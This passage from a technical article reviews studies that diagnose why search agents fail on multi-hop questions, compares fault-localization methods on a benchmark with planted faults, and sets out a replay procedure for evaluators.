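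Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, split failures on BrowseComp-Plus more simply. They gave six open-weight agents the same retriever and tools. They called a failure a retrieval gap if no answer document appeared in any search result, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Utilization gaps include cases where the agent never opened the answer document or lacked other evidence it needed, so the category is much broader than reader error.

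The six agents' accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%, and in five of them retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of the failures. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but most of Kimi's failures were utilization gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps, so a team would have a different main problem to fix in each.

Runs that end without an answer distort these counts. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer on 38% of questions, nearly always because its input had outgrown the context window. Retrieval gaps made up 57% of all its failures but only 39% of its wrong answers. It follows that about 62% of the unfinished runs had not found an answer document. For Kimi, retrieval gaps made up 48% of all failures but only 24% of wrong answers. Evaluators should count unfinished runs separately, because a larger window or a better stopping rule may help those runs more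 than a new retriever would.

Splitting failures by the stage reached can also mislead. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorted errors into wrong document, wrong page, and wrong answer despite the right page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of wrong documents among the agents, 4.0%, but the highest rate of wrong answers from the right page. This does not necessarily mean it reads poorly, because an agent that passes the early stages more often has more chances to fail at the last one.

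Pagadala and colleagues controlled what reached the agent. When they put a page containing the answer first in the search results, the agents often didn't open it. When they put the decisive passage directly into the input, Qwen3.5 scored 51 points higher than with a neutral passage, and Nemotron scored 22 points higher. Even then, Nemotron used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs. These tests covered only 25 or 26 questions per model, all of which the model had previously got wrong, so the effect sizes are rough.

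In a separate comparison on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of answer documents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). An evaluator who measured only the share of documents found would have reported a clear improvement.

### Plant a fault and see who finds it

A diagnosis of a real failure is hard to check, because nobody knows for certain which step caused it. AgenticRAG-FP, the benchmark by Pothuru and colleagues, avoids this by creating failures with known causes:

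1. Run an agent on a multi-hop question and keep the run only if the answer is correct.
2. Corrupt one step, for example by emptying the search results, replacing them with irrelevant documents or changing a fact in a relevant passage.
3. Let the agent continue from there, writing new queries and running new searches.
4. If the final answer is now wrong, ask each diagnostic method which step was corrupted.

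Pothuru and colleagues compared four methods for finding the faulty step. The coverage method checks how many words of the correct final answer appear in each step's passages and selects the earliest step that falls below a threshold. The model judge reads the whole record and selects the earliest step it considers faulty. The other two methods repair one step at a time by repeating its search on the clean documents, and select the first step whose repair corrects the answer. One keeps all the other steps unchanged, and the other has the agent redo every step after the repaired one.

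The table gives the share of failures in which each method named the right step, with the number of failures in brackets.

| Method | Bad search results, step 1 (43) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) | Altered fact, step 1 (91) | Step 2 (51) | Step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Repair one step, keep the rest | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
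| Repair one step, redo the rest | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |

The coverage method's high score at step 1 is misleading, because the method attributed 96 of the 100 failures with bad search results to that step. The early steps of a multi-hop question rarely contain the final answer, so they nearly always fall below the threshold. Attributing every failure to step 1 would have scored 1.00 at step 1 and 0.00 at the later steps. Scoring each step against the fact it needed might work better, and MuSiQue's labels would allow it.

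The method that redoes the rest probably fails at step 2 for a different reason: it tries step 1 first. Redoing everything after step 1 also redoes step 2, which removes the planted fault, so the answer is often correct and the method wrongly identifies step 1 as the source. Trying the last step first should avoid this, because redoing step 3 leaves the fault at step 2 in place. Pothuru and colleagues have built this option into their software but have not yet reported results with it.

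Keeping the other steps unchanged has the opposite weakness. If the agent based its third query on a wrong fact from step 2, repairing only step 2 leaves the bad third step in place, and the answer may stay wrong.

In one example, the agent had to name the president of a new country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. At step 2, the software changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison", and the agent eventually reported that the documents did not name the president. The coverage method picked step 1 as the faulty step, the judge picked step 3, and only the repair that kept the other steps picked step 2, which was correct. This swap is a cruder fault than most real ones.

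The samples are small. For altered facts at step 2, the judge scores 0.49 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.63) and the repair method scores 0.59 (0.45 to 0.72), so neither is clearly better. Comparisons across columns are also unreliable because the failures at different steps come from largely different questions. The repair methods have no result for altered facts at step 3 because they tried only two steps.

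All four methods were also given the correct final answer. Evaluators with a test set have it too, so they can still use the methods, but accuracy would probably be lower on live questions without reference answers. Pothuru and colleagues have not yet run a control in which the agent resumes from an uncorrupted step, so some failures they attribute to the planted fault may be ordinary variation between runs.

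The agents often recovered. With bad search results, they still answered correctly in 82–84% of runs. With altered facts, they answered correctly in about 70% of runs when the fault was at step 1 or 2, but in only 27% when it was at step 3, where there was little left to search. The altered text appeared in a later query in only 19 of the 301 runs that had a later query. Searching the logged queries for a wrong fact will therefore miss most cases where it misled the agent.

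### Replay from the suspect step

These experiments suggest a procedure for an evaluator's own system.

1. Freeze a copy of the documents and the search index, so that the same query returns the same results.
2. Log every round. The log needs the query, the ranked results, the text the model actually saw, the documents it opened, its notes, the input length and the reason the run ended.
3. Set aside the runs that ended without an answer. In the others, compare each round with the steps the question requires, and mark the first wrong note, misdirected query or missing passage as the suspect.
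4. Swap one component at a time across the whole test set. Change the retriever and keep the model, then change the model and keep the retriever, then supply the evidence directly. This shows which component is worth improving on average.
5. For individual errors, restart the run at the suspect step with one thing corrected, and let the system continue as it normally would.

In the Luahoko example, the model confused two passages in round 1, searched for Zambia's continent in round 2 and answered "Africa". The evaluator could try these restarts:

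| Where the run restarts | What the evaluator changes | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, after the search | Adds the passage on Tonga's continent | Missing evidence caused the error |
| Round 2, before the search | Replaces the query with one about the Kingdom of Tonga | The query was at fault, and the retriever could have found the passage |
| Round 2, before the model writes its query | Corrects the note to say that Luahoko is in Tonga | The misreading in round 1 caused the bad query |
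| Round 1, before the model reads | Removes the distractors and keeps the Luahoko passage | Length or misleading text caused the misreading |
| Any of these points | Nothing | The original error may have been chance |

More than one restart can correct the answer, because an evaluator can fix an early fault where it occurs or repair its effects later in the run. If the last two changes both work, the original fault is in round 1, even though the log shows the passage missing in round 2. If the corrected query still does not retrieve the passage, the retriever also has a fault.

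As with edited inputs, the evaluator should run each restart about ten times, including the one with no change. Repetition matters even more here because a small difference in an agent's first query can lead it to retrieve entirely different documents.
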